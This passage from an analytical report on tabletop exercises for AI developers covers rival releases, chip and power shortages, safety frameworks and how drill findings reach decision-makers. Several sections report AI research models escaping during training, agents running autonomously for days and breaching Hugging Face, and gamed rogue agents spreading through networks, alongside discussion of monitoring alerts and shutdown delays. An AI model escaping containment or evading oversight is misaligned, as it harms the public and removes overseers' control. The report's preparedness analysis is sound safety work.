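A company that does not want to wait may reason that it can release the model now and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It can cut off access while the model runs only on computers it controls, but this cannot undo harm already done, and it no longer works once somebody else has the weights. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the theft of model weights or research secrets as one of the most common events in all their games. The rules encourage players to use their cyber power, so the games cannot show how often real thieves would succeed, but they are a good reason to include a thief in any exercise in which the company relies on withdrawal.

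The European exercises on cyber misuse examined the same problem from the government's side. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The German, Dutch and French officials began with FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the story, their government had publicly backed and funded its developer. The officials could put pressure on the company, but that meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. They also had no reliable way to judge the model's risks themselves, so they depended on what the developer told them. Because nobody had agreed in advance when such attacks become a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing.

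The rival model in the second turn had few safety constraints and was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its weights. Shamir and colleagues say that this eliminated the leverage the officials had in the first turn. The sessions tested governments' assumptions that they can assess a model, that they will act against a company they have funded, and that there is a company to act against. The officials all played cabinet members, so the results provide little evidence about whether FlowGPT's developer would have withdrawn it.

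A developer could replay the second turn from the company's side. A minister phones to ask the company to withdraw its model, an hour after the sales team has reported that customers are already trying the free rival. Some managers will argue that withdrawal no longer protects anyone. Whether they are right depends on how many of the criminals would switch to the rival, and how quickly. An amateur used to a hosted model may not manage to set up a downloaded one, while a professional gang probably will.

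RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario starts after AI agents have spread through networks around the world, when it is too late to withdraw them. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue agent was responsible. Smith and colleagues report that the players therefore stressed preparation before a crisis, including fast analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

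Those four sessions tested the US government's assumption that it can identify an attacker and then choose a response. The organisers scripted the agents' spread, so the sessions are not evidence that a real model could spread that far. But they raise a question that a developer can test in an afternoon. If the White House asks whether an attack came from one of the company's models, how long will the company need to answer, and will anyone believe it?

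The 26 later games in the same series dealt with loss of control more broadly. RAND's synthesis covers "Cyber Surprise" and four other scenarios: "Remote Control", "Business and Civil Society", and two about energy in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. All five assume that AI advances faster than governance. The games tested how ready governments and other institutions are to respond, and the synthesis collects what players thought they would need if public trust, the economy and technical control of AI were all at risk of collapse. RAND wants corporate leaders to use the findings too, but a game that starts from failed governance cannot show whether a developer would have prevented the crisis by delaying a model.

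### A rival ten days ahead

To test whether a rival's release would change the company's decision, the organisers need to give the managers a deadline. Suppose the managers learn that a rival will release a comparable model in ten days. The company's testers cannot rule out that its new model has crossed a capability threshold, and the safeguards for that threshold will take six weeks to put in place.

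The managers first have to decide what "cannot rule out" means under their rules. When OpenAI was in this position with Astra, it tightened security without waiting for a final determination. Under its framework, the company should also start building safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold. But the framework forbids deployment without safeguards only for models that have crossed the threshold, and it allows the company to order further tests before deciding whether a model has done so. If further tests would take two weeks, the managers have at least four options.

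| Choice | When customers get the model | What has to be true for this to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rival | Day 10 | The model is below the threshold, or the company can withdraw it before anyone does serious harm |
| Test first, then build safeguards if necessary | Day 14 or day 56 | The tests give the right answer |
| Test and build safeguards at the same time | Day 14 or day 42 | The tests give the right answer |
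| Start with approved organisations | Day 10 for some, day 42 for the rest | The company picks trustworthy users, and nobody steals their access |

Starting work on the safeguards at once saves two weeks if the model is over the threshold. If there is an even chance of that, the average release date is day 28 when the tests and safeguards start together and day 35 when the tests come first. However, there is also an even chance that the company builds safeguards it does not yet need. Releasing the model to approved organisations is a compromise, and OpenAI's framework lists trusted access among the possible safeguards, but the company would have to vet the first users within ten days.

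A rough calculation shows why managers may still prefer to match the rival. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold. If it is, releasing it 32 days before the safeguards are ready adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The expected damage is 0.3 × 0.01 × $200 billion, or $600 million. If every day of delay costs the company $10 million, waiting costs $320 million, so it is worth waiting when all the damage is counted. But the company might expect to pay only a tenth of the damage itself. That is $60 million, less than the cost of waiting, so its finance director would recommend an early release.

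The rival's release changes the result even for someone who counts everybody's losses. If half of the expected damage would happen through the rival's model anyway, the company's early release adds only $300 million in expected damage, slightly less than the cost of waiting. All these figures are invented, and a small change in any of them can reverse the answer. A company that redoes the calculation each time will therefore be tempted to choose estimates that favour release, which is a good reason to write a rule about competitors beforehand.

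OpenAI's framework allows it to lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information showing that they are.

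On the Monday of the exercise, the clause does not help managers who want to release early. They know the rival's release date, but they have no proof that its model is over the threshold or lacks comparable safeguards. They can start examining the model on day 10. If that takes a week, they could lower their own requirements on day 17 at the earliest, when the full safeguards are only 25 days away. They would also have to show that a second poorly protected model adds little risk, which is plausible if both models are equally good at the dangerous task, but much less so if the company's own model is better or has far more users.

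A rival can influence OpenAI's decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause on competitors. The internal group that recommends whether to deploy a model also considers the existing risk from other developers' models when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The public acknowledgement is required only under the clause. In an exercise, the facilitator should make the managers state whether they are invoking the clause or considering rivals' models as part of judging the safeguards.

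If the threshold in doubt is Critical, the main issue shifts from release to further development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, the company let some Astra training continue under what it called its strictest level of security. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, so the clause on competitors may change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, does not replace the older framework.

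Anthropic's original policy would have given its managers a clearer instruction. It implicitly required the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The reasoning is much the same as in the dice example, where a team that waits alone improves the odds only a little. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone who pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic had always said in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

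The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. When the February rewrite came out, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company whose rival will release a comparable model in ten days has almost no lead. If that condition still applies, the policy would not oblige Anthropic's managers to pause in that case, though they could choose to. If the rival were a year behind, they would need another reason to go ahead.

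OpenAI's clause therefore depends on what a rival has already done, which the company has to prove, while Anthropic's reported condition depends on how close the rival is. Closeness is harder to measure, and managers in a close race will probably find the condition easy to meet. Organisers of an exercise can test either rule by changing one fact at a time. They might move the rival's release from ten days away to six months away, or replace its announcement with a rumour from a journalist.

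The scenario can also have the rival change its plans. On day 11, the managers learn that the rival has found a safety problem of its own and postponed its release by two months. If they have already released their model to match the rival, the facilitator can ask them to try to withdraw it.

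## Testing assumptions about chips, power and money

A company that delays a release goes without the revenue from it but must still pay for chips, electricity and staff, so its promise to wait is less reliable when money is short. A supply shock can also leave too little computing power for safety tests and monitoring.

*The AI Power Surge*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, models the growth of the American generative AI industry with financing, hardware and electric power as possible constraints. It considers booms lasting two years, five years, and eight or more. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a five-year boom would end in late 2027, so a developer whose safety plan needs a bigger budget in 2028 is assuming a boom of eight years or more.

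### How a shock reaches safety work

A blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would stop new chips from arriving but leave the installed ones running. It would mainly hurt companies that had already committed their future supply. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, expects 150 by next year, and has promised customers 25 of the extra 50. If the new chips don't come, it has to take those 25 units from training or safety work. A memory shortage has a similar effect, because AI processors need large amounts of fast memory. A rich company may be able to avoid losing compute by outbidding others for memory, but this would raise its costs.

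Power cuts take effect faster, because a grid operator that runs short may tell a data centre to reduce its consumption within hours. The managers then have to choose what to switch off. Safety tests are an obvious choice because they are easy to resume later and nobody outside the company notices when they stop, whereas customers complain as soon as their service fails. In a long shortage, the tests may stay off for months.

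A company that loses an investor keeps its chips for a while but may have to cut staff. In the earlier example, the company needed 150 days to build safeguards and had 94 to spare. If ten engineers were doing that work and three left, it would take about 214 days, assuming the work divides evenly, leaving about 30 days to spare.

If a developer rents its compute and the cloud provider fails, the developer must move its models to whichever data centre has room. The weights then sit on computers that its security team has never inspected, and its monitoring may not work there at first. The developer might replace the lost compute within two weeks, but it could not recover weights stolen during the move.

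Someone may also cause a shortage deliberately. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when either country might attack parts of the other's AI industry to slow it down. In the seven games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players acted as government policymakers while China exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs, in a campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond usefully, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart.

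RAND scripted the attacks, but a developer in that position would have to divide its remaining compute before it knew whether another data centre was about to go offline. RAND also recommends that AI companies make credible safety commitments, because the campaign succeeded with people who already distrusted the companies. A company that cut its safety tests in response to an attack would add to that distrust.

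### Taiwan in *Intelligence Rising*

*Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and technology companies, offers the most detailed published findings on chip shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that compute was highly contentious in most games. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and seized TSMC's factories. Western companies then had to rely on factories elsewhere, which set them back significantly. In some cases, China gained compute by restarting the captured factories.

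China could also blockade Taiwan's chip exports. In one example, this slowed research at American companies and provoked a US response that made the world less stable, even though the two sides contained the escalation. The facilitators concluded that supply disruptions tend to slow AI progress without stopping it, and also cause instability and mistrust. They found that Taiwan came up often but generally didn't determine the game's outcome.

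The rules largely explain why progress slowed but did not stop. Each team had a single score for research capacity, which combined researchers, data and compute. A blockade reduced that score, but the team could continue with what remained. In the earlier dice example, a team with six dice had a 67 per cent chance of completing a project each turn, so it took 1.5 turns on average. If a blockade removes half of its dice, the chance falls to 42 per cent and the average rises to 2.4 turns. The team still almost always gets the technology, but later. If the rules had required a minimum number of chips to train an advanced model, a blockade could have stopped progress altogether.

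The result on instability is also hard to separate from the game's rules. The game scores global stability out of 10, starting at 7. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the score dropping to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed harms from AI or hostile acts between the United States and China. Stability can therefore fall this far without a blockade, and the published findings don't show how much a blockade adds to the drop.

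The invasions depended less on the rules, because players could attempt almost any policy action. But the game scored the Chinese team on military power, and players who start a war over chips don't face its real consequences. The one-third figure shows how often players thought an invasion was worthwhile, and is a poor basis for estimating the chance of a real one.

At a participant's request, the designers added a separate mechanism for compute. This makes the game better suited to studying shortages, but it may also cause more conflicts over chips, because players tend to compete for whatever a game counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that supply disruptions often come up, but that the game's focus on strategy prevents players from exploring them in detail. A developer that wants to know what its managers would do to the safety budget in a shortage needs a separate exercise.

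### Energy scenarios and the crisis of 2026

RAND's summary of its 26 games gives no plot or separate findings for the two energy scenarios, about Europe and the Korean Peninsula. The summary of RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, which covers 17 games held in Europe or using European scenarios, is just as general. It reports that players identified the issues, capabilities and playbooks Europe would need to deal with harmful effects of AI. Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, says the games are meant to prepare for such events, not to predict them. So far, the energy scenarios give a developer topics for an exercise but no evidence about its own plan.

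Events in 2026 offer more specific material for scenarios. In March, a war began in the Persian Gulf, and within two weeks the European gas price had almost doubled to its highest level since early 2023. The consultancy Deloitte points out that Europe gets little of its oil and gas from the region. A company that checked only where its own electricity came from would therefore have missed the risk.

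In April, OpenAI paused a data centre project in Britain, citing high electricity costs and regulatory uncertainty, and shortly afterwards pulled back from an investment in Norway. The European think tank interface, which reports both decisions, notes that a large AI cluster can need hundreds of megawatts at a single site. An exercise could use a similar cancellation. The managers learn that a site due to open in nine months will not be built. The head of research has already assigned its chips to a training run, and the head of safety was counting on some of them for monitoring.

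They may not find a replacement quickly. In March, RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 US locations, including 17 government energy sites and three retired plants. Most showed only moderate potential for large AI data centres.

South Korea shows how a shortage of one input can lead to a shortage of another. President Lee Jae Myung cited the Iran war as a reason to move faster to clean power, according to *A devil's bargain cripples Korea's energy security* (2026), an April opinion column in the Taipei Times. South Korea aims to generate 70 per cent of its electricity from clean sources, including nuclear, by 2030, but the column describes it as one of the heaviest users of coal per person. South Korean companies also make much of the fast memory used with AI chips. If a fuel crisis interrupted their production,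 an American developer could run short of memory some months later, even if its own power supply was secure. Managers who assign chips and electricity to different people may miss this connection, so it is worth testing.

### When the money runs out

The Plateau scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes a loss of funding. AI companies run out of high-quality data, their products fail to transform the economy as promised, and a trade war raises the cost of American data centres, so investors lose interest. The largest models still use more than 100 times as much training compute as GPT-4 by mid-2026, because the companies had paid for the data centres before the downturn. By the end of that year, the companies can no longer train larger models.

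A developer can use investors' commitments for new data centres as a signpost, because they fall well before the supply of compute does. Tracking them gives the developer time to decide what it will protect.

In early 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, stakes its future on one last training run that uses five times more compute than any public model. In the first ending, the model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and many start-ups close or turn to consulting. In the second, the run produces a large capability jump. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods, and four months later another company, OmniAI, releases a comparable model that anyone can download. In December 2027, researchers remove its safeguards, and criminals start using uncensored versions for automated hacking.

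The scenario's dates already look wrong, because it has progress flattening during 2026, when measured time horizons were still growing quickly. But its combination of little money and a sudden leap in capability is a demanding test of a safety plan. A company in FrontierAI's position can't know beforehand whether it is paying for a failure or a breakthrough. If it gets a breakthrough, it badly needs to sell the result and has little money left for safeguards.

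A developer could run its own exercise on what happens to FrontierAI's safety staff during the drought, which the scenario does not cover. The organisers would ask managers to cut all other spending by a third to pay for the run, then give some groups the first ending and others the second. The groups given the breakthrough would see whether they had dismissed people they now need.

### When supply suddenly grows

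A developer can also gain compute unexpectedly, for example by buying a bankrupt rival's data centre cheaply. Suppose a training run uses 50 units of compute for 90 days. If the company acquires another 50 units and puts them all into training, it can finish the run in 45 days. If it runs safety tests every 90 days, its staff could use the new model for six weeks before the next scheduled test. The company could also keep the run at 90 days and use twice as much compute, which would probably produce a stronger model than it had planned for when it set its safety schedule.

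An efficiency gain is harder to notice than an increase in chips because purchase records won't show it. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute, the company can do as much as it could with four times as many chips. A rule that requires extra tests above a certain amount of training compute will also stop working as intended, because equally capable models can now be trained with less compute.

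In the Centre's second ending, governments ban companies from openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. After a fourfold efficiency gain, a company could reach the same capability with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and publish the model legally. A developer can avoid this problem in its own rules by multiplying the compute it uses by its best estimate of the efficiency gain. A facilitator could announce such a gain midway through an exercise and see whether anyone proposes an earlier test.

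### A rule for dividing scarce compute

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for training, 35 for customers and 15 for safety testing and monitoring. If it loses 30 units but its contracts require it to keep serving customers in full, 35 units remain for training and safety. If managers divide these in the old proportion of 50 to 15, safety gets 35 × 15/65, or about 8 units. A 30 per cent cut in total supply therefore reduces the safety allocation by 46 per cent.

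The head of research might defend this as fair, because training has also lost 46 per cent and new models will arrive later. That argument works reasonably well for testing, since slower training gives the testers more time, but not for monitoring, because customers are using the existing models as much as before. If 9 of the original 15 safety units were for monitoring and 6 for tests, the remaining 8 units would not even cover the monitoring, leaving none for tests.

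The simplest rule to set beforehand is to keep safety compute at 15 units whatever happens. Another rule takes less from training by matching safety compute to the work. It reserves 9 units for monitoring and adds 0.12 units of testing for every unit of training, the original ratio of 6 to 50. The table shows how each rule affects training time.

| | Training | Customers | Safety | Time for a run that used to take 90 days |
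|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 50 | 35 | 15 | 90 days |
| Shared in proportion | 26.9 | 35 | 8.1 | 167 days |
| Safety keeps 15 units | 20 | 35 | 15 | 225 days |
| Safety matches the work | 23.2 | 35 | 11.8 | 194 days |

The fixed floor delays the next model by 58 days compared with proportional sharing, and the matching rule delays it by 27. Whether managers would accept either delay depends on whether rivals are slowed too. A blockade that hits every developer slows rivals as well, but if only this company's cloud provider has failed, rivals continue at full speed and the head of research will press hard for an exception.

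Both rules fail if the company loses much more. With only 40 units left, it cannot give customers their full 35 and keep 15 for safety, even if it stops all training. It would have to cut customers to 25 units, which it can do only if their contracts allow it. The company therefore has to settle the rule before it signs the contracts, and customers will expect a lower price for a service it may interrupt. A 10 per cent discount on 10 of the 35 units would reduce its revenue from customers by about 3 per cent.

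RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends a similar arrangement for governments, which would authorise emergency spending in advance and release it once job losses from AI crossed a threshold. A developer's board could likewise approve the compute rule before a shortage and have it apply automatically when supply falls by, say, 10 per cent. The rule also needs to define safety work, or managers may meet the target by counting ordinary product tests.

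A simple exercise on this uses 100 tokens. The heads of research, sales and safety start with 50, 35 and 15. The facilitator then takes away 30 tokens, and the three have ten minutes to agree on how to divide the rest. They play once without the rule and once with it. In the second round, the head of research can ask to borrow five of the safety tokens for two weeks, since a temporary loan is probably the easiest way to get around the rule.

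The facilitator should also play a round in which supply grows. If the company gains 50 units, a fixed floor leaves safety with the same 15 while training could double. Under the matching rule, safety rises to about 20 units and training gets about 95. The 90-day run would still finish in 48 days, so the company also needs to schedule its tests by training progress rather than by date.

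## How results enter safety decisions

During a ten-minute game, the heads of research, sales and safety can agree on a sensible rule for scarce compute that their company never adopts. For the game to affect real decisions, someone has to write down what it showed, someone with authority has to change the plan, and someone has to check later that the change works.

### From an observation to a changed plan

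Suppose the notetaker's timeline from the password game shows that the head of research heard about the supplier's call at 9.10 and the head of security at 10.00. Nobody ordered the model switched off until 11.20, because nobody in the room knew who was allowed to.

An after-action report, the written record of what an exercise showed and what should change, is more useful when it describes a fault precisely enough that a second test can show whether it is gone. Everyone could agree that "communication needs improvement" without having to do anything about it. A more precise finding here would be that the company took 130 minutes to get from the call to an order, and that its plan names no one who can order an internal model turned off.

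One person then needs to be responsible for acting on the finding. The safety team is often given this job because it ran the exercise, but it cannot give itself the power to switch off the research department's model, so in this case the chief executive has to be responsible. The deadline should depend on when the fault could next do harm. If the next model reaches the engineers in eight weeks and the new procedure takes three weeks to write and approve, work has to start within five weeks.

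| Step | In the password game | How the company can lose the finding |
|---|---|---|
| After-action report | A timeline of who knew what, and when | The notetaker records the decisions and leaves out the delays |
| Finding | 130 minutes to an order, and no one named to give it | The wording is too vague to test |
| Owner | The chief executive | It goes to a team without the authority to act |
| Deadline | Before the next model reaches the engineers | A product launch takes priority |
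| Change | One person on every shift may switch off any internal model | Managers approve the procedure, but engineers never build the switch |
| Repeat exercise | Different managers, a new story, an order within 30 minutes | The company reuses the script and the players remember the answer |

Small losses at each step add up. If an exercise produces 24 findings and four out of five get through each of the six steps, only about six lead to a tested change.

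Some findings should change a number in the safety framework. In the earlier calculation, a company tested every 90 days, needed 150 days to build safeguards and faced capabilities that doubled every 122 days, so its threshold had to be at least 3.9 times its alarm level. Suppose an exercise with a surprise test result shows that managers take 20 days to order the work. The company then needs 170 days, and the multiple rises to 4.4, so it should lower its alarm from about 26 per cent of the threshold to 23 per cent. Alternatively, it could let the head of safety start the work without a meeting, which would recover the 20 days and probably cost the company less.

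Findings are easier to enforce when they are attached to a decision the company must make anyway. One candidate is the safety review OpenAI holds before internal use. If the reviewers also had to see a list of overdue findings, the owner of the password finding could not ignore it for long.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety drills

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised regular safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, and a fast-track process for emergencies. The April 2025 version kept the fast track. OpenAI wrote in that version's change log that it would "deprioritize" drills and focus on continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work, which it considered more durable.

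A yearly drill shows how one group of people behaved on one afternoon, while testers can attack a filter every week. Testing can show whether a monitoring system raises an alert, but a drill is needed to find out what people do after it.

The escape of a research model in September 2026 suggests that the second question matters more. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a human responder began to review the alert three minutes after the system raised it. The run took two and a half hours to stop, so somebody was already looking at the problem for nearly all of that time. There may have been good reasons for the delay, such as needing to work out what the model had done. A drill would have given OpenAI an estimate beforehand of how long that would take.

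OpenAI ran something close to a repeat exercise on the July attack on Hugging Face by replaying the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring in place. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The result is encouraging, but the test favored the monitoring because OpenAI had expanded it after the attack and its designers already knew the case. The replay also didn't require anyone to make a decision. Thirty hours is plenty of notice if staff take two and a half hours to stop a run, but a faster attack could leave them much less time.

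The fast track covers rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because OpenAI learns something new about a model's safety. The company can then ask its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with OpenAI's leadership. The framework sets no time limit for these steps and names no deputy for the chair. A tabletop exercise could test whether anyone else can start the process if the risk emerges at two in the morning on a Sunday while the chair is on a long flight.

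OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) refers to the older document for its decision-making rules, so the fast track still applies. The framework does not mention drills, but it describes an incident response plan with procedures for detecting an AI safety incident, judging its severity and notifying the right teams. Investigators then look for the root cause, and OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons and address unfinished actions. The detailed response plan could be stricter, but the published text makes a written record of lessons optional even after a real incident.

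### Who would receive a finding at OpenAI

After the July attack, OpenAI said it would take its completed review to the Safety Advisory Group and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The published rules do not guarantee that exercise results will go to either body. The reports that normally go to the advisory group cover a model's capabilities and safeguards, whereas the password finding is about managers.

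Exercise results can enter OpenAI's safety decisions in two ways under its Preparedness Framework. If the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework also lists examples of how the company could show that its monitoring works, including a study in which people with the relevant expertise reliably understand alerts and act on them before significant harm occurs. A drill is about the most direct way to produce that evidence. If managers took 130 minutes to act in a scenario where the harm began after 60, the drill would show that the monitoring fails as a safeguard.

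OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations to the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse decisions, so the committee is the natural place to send a finding about the chief executive's own behaviour. Someone other than the chief executive should send it the after-action report, because the committee can act only on what it is told. Employees can also report possible violations of the framework, but a slow or confused decision isn't necessarily a violation.

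A reorganisation can leave nobody responsible for a finding. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson denied this and said the company still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to one person. Both accounts describe work divided among several specialists. In such a structure, it is clear who should handle a finding on biological risks, but any of the specialists could be responsible for one on who may switch off a model, so it may be left unassigned.

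Even a finding that reaches the right people may not oblige them to act. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts claimed the company had failed to add the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It said the model had not demonstrated this ability.

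The framework supports both readings to some extent. The safeguards column in its table of thresholds requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a High model, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on is in the next column, which explains the risk. Fortune noted that the models in the July incident reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower reading. A company could find such an ambiguity in an hour by giving two managers the same framework and test result and asking each separately which safeguards are now due.

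Deadlines tied to events can fail too, if the event comes early. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios, when it announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. A company that promises to fix a fault "before the next model" should therefore also set a date.

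Anthropic's published policy once went further on exercises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), an assessment of developers' plans, lists "incident readiness exercises" among the policy's features. The policy in force at the time gave three examples of incidents to prepare for: having to pause training because a model had reached a threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe weakness in a released model. These examples fit the assumptions about capability jumps and deployment well, but none involves a shortage of chips or money. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2025 description may no longer be accurate.

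### Planning for the aftermath

In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), which reprints the report, says the executives expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It could begin with a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test, or with somebody finding a harmful use for a model already on the market. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

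OpenAI confirmed that it "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, and said that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. This description fits a tabletop exercise, so the company evidently still holds exercises of some kind after making drills a lower priority. OpenAI did not say who takes part, whether the exercises test a safety plan, or what it has changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment.

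The planning that Axios describes includes red-teaming of worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives believe that regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. They assume that Democrats, stronger after the midterm elections, will move quickly to shut AI down. They also expect obstacles, including a Congress that lacks the expertise to respond, an economy that depends on AI investment, and models that anyone can already download.

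Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), an unsigned article, calls the wish to shape legislation the most revealing part of the report. It also points to a commercial interest. Many cybersecurity specialists think only AI can stop rogue AI, so companies could argue that the public needs their products for protection even as they face demands to stop selling dangerous capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* complains that it is unclear what the heads of several companies have done about a slowdown they have agreed is needed.

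Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes the planning more sympathetically, as a sign that some AI leaders take the danger seriously enough to want policymakers prepared. In RAND's games, officials facing an AI crisis repeatedly asked for playbooks and lacked reliable information about what the models could do. AI companies could help with both, so briefing Congress before a crisis may well improve the response.

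The objection is stronger when it is about how the results are used. If executives play through an escape from a test environment and the only product is a briefing for senators, the finding goes to the lobbying team and the test environment doesn't change. Freedom Bunker makes the useful point that an escape and a misused product need different preventive measures, even though both could produce the same political crisis. An exercise that starts the day after the attack doesn't distinguish between them. A company could learn more from the same session by working backwards after the political discussion to find when someone at the company could have prevented each attack.

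### The CISA exercise and its playbook

The clearest public example of an AI exercise leading to a finished document comes from government. In June 2024, CISA, the US agency responsible for cybersecurity, brought together more than 50 experts for a four-hour tabletop exercise. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes it as the first joint simulation by federal officials, companies that operate AI models and cybersecurity firms of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. CISA intended the exercise to inform a playbook. It held a second exercise in September 2024 and published the playbook in January 2025.

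Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from a typical hack. The document CISA produced is mainly a guide to sharing information. It sets out what companies should tell the agency about attacks and weaknesses in AI systems, and how the agency and its partners can use that information. This focus on sharing information is a plausible lesson from a session in which dozens of people from different organisations had to piece together a single attack.

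It is harder to establish how much the exercise changed the playbook. CISA already wanted a playbook and was responsible for getting companies to share information, so it could have written something similar without the exercise. To tell which passages came from the exercise, an outsider would need to see a draft from before June 2024 or a list of findings from the session. The second exercise also makes it harder to credit the first with any particular idea.

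CISA had an owner and a product for turning findings into changes. A developer that reads the playbook gets neither, because sharing information with the agency is voluntary. The company still has to decide who will call the agency, how soon, and whether that person needs a lawyer's permission. It could test this by giving its security team a hypothetical theft of model weights and timing how long the team takes to write a message the company would be willing to send.

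### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm.

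OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of both sets of rules. The document covers incident response, reporting to the authorities and an assessment of the framework at least once every 12 months, but it does not commit OpenAI to any exercises. The company's lawyers presumably concluded that neither set of rules requires them.

A 24-hour reporting deadline gives a company some reason to rehearse, because a company that has never decided what counts as an imminent risk would have little time to do so. But a failed exercise is not itself an incident, so managers who learn from one that they would need two hours to stop a runaway model would not have to report it.

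European rules may indirectly oblige developers to respond to exercise results. For its most capable models, OpenAI has to document why it considers the risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a list of load-bearing assumptions with signposts. If the company later has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for the justification has been materially undermined, it will reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate. If the justification relied on staff stopping a dangerous run within 30 minutes, for example, and they took two hours in all three exercises, it would be difficult to argue that the basis still held. However, the duty depends on what the company originally wrote, and a vaguer justification would be harder to undermine.

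The definition of harm also affects which findings count. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An exercise that ends in a cyberattack causing $5 billion in losses would therefore fall within the second framework's definition but far below the first's threshold. Managers who check only the *Preparedness Framework*, the older of the two, could treat the result as minor.

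California's law may also discourage developers from promising drills, because they must comply with the frameworks they publish and can face civil penalties if they do not. A company that promises a yearly drill could be penalised for skipping it. OpenAI decided to deprioritise drills about five months before the governor signed the law, so the law cannot explain that decision, but it gives companies a reason not to restore written commitments to drills.

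### Should exercises be mandatory?

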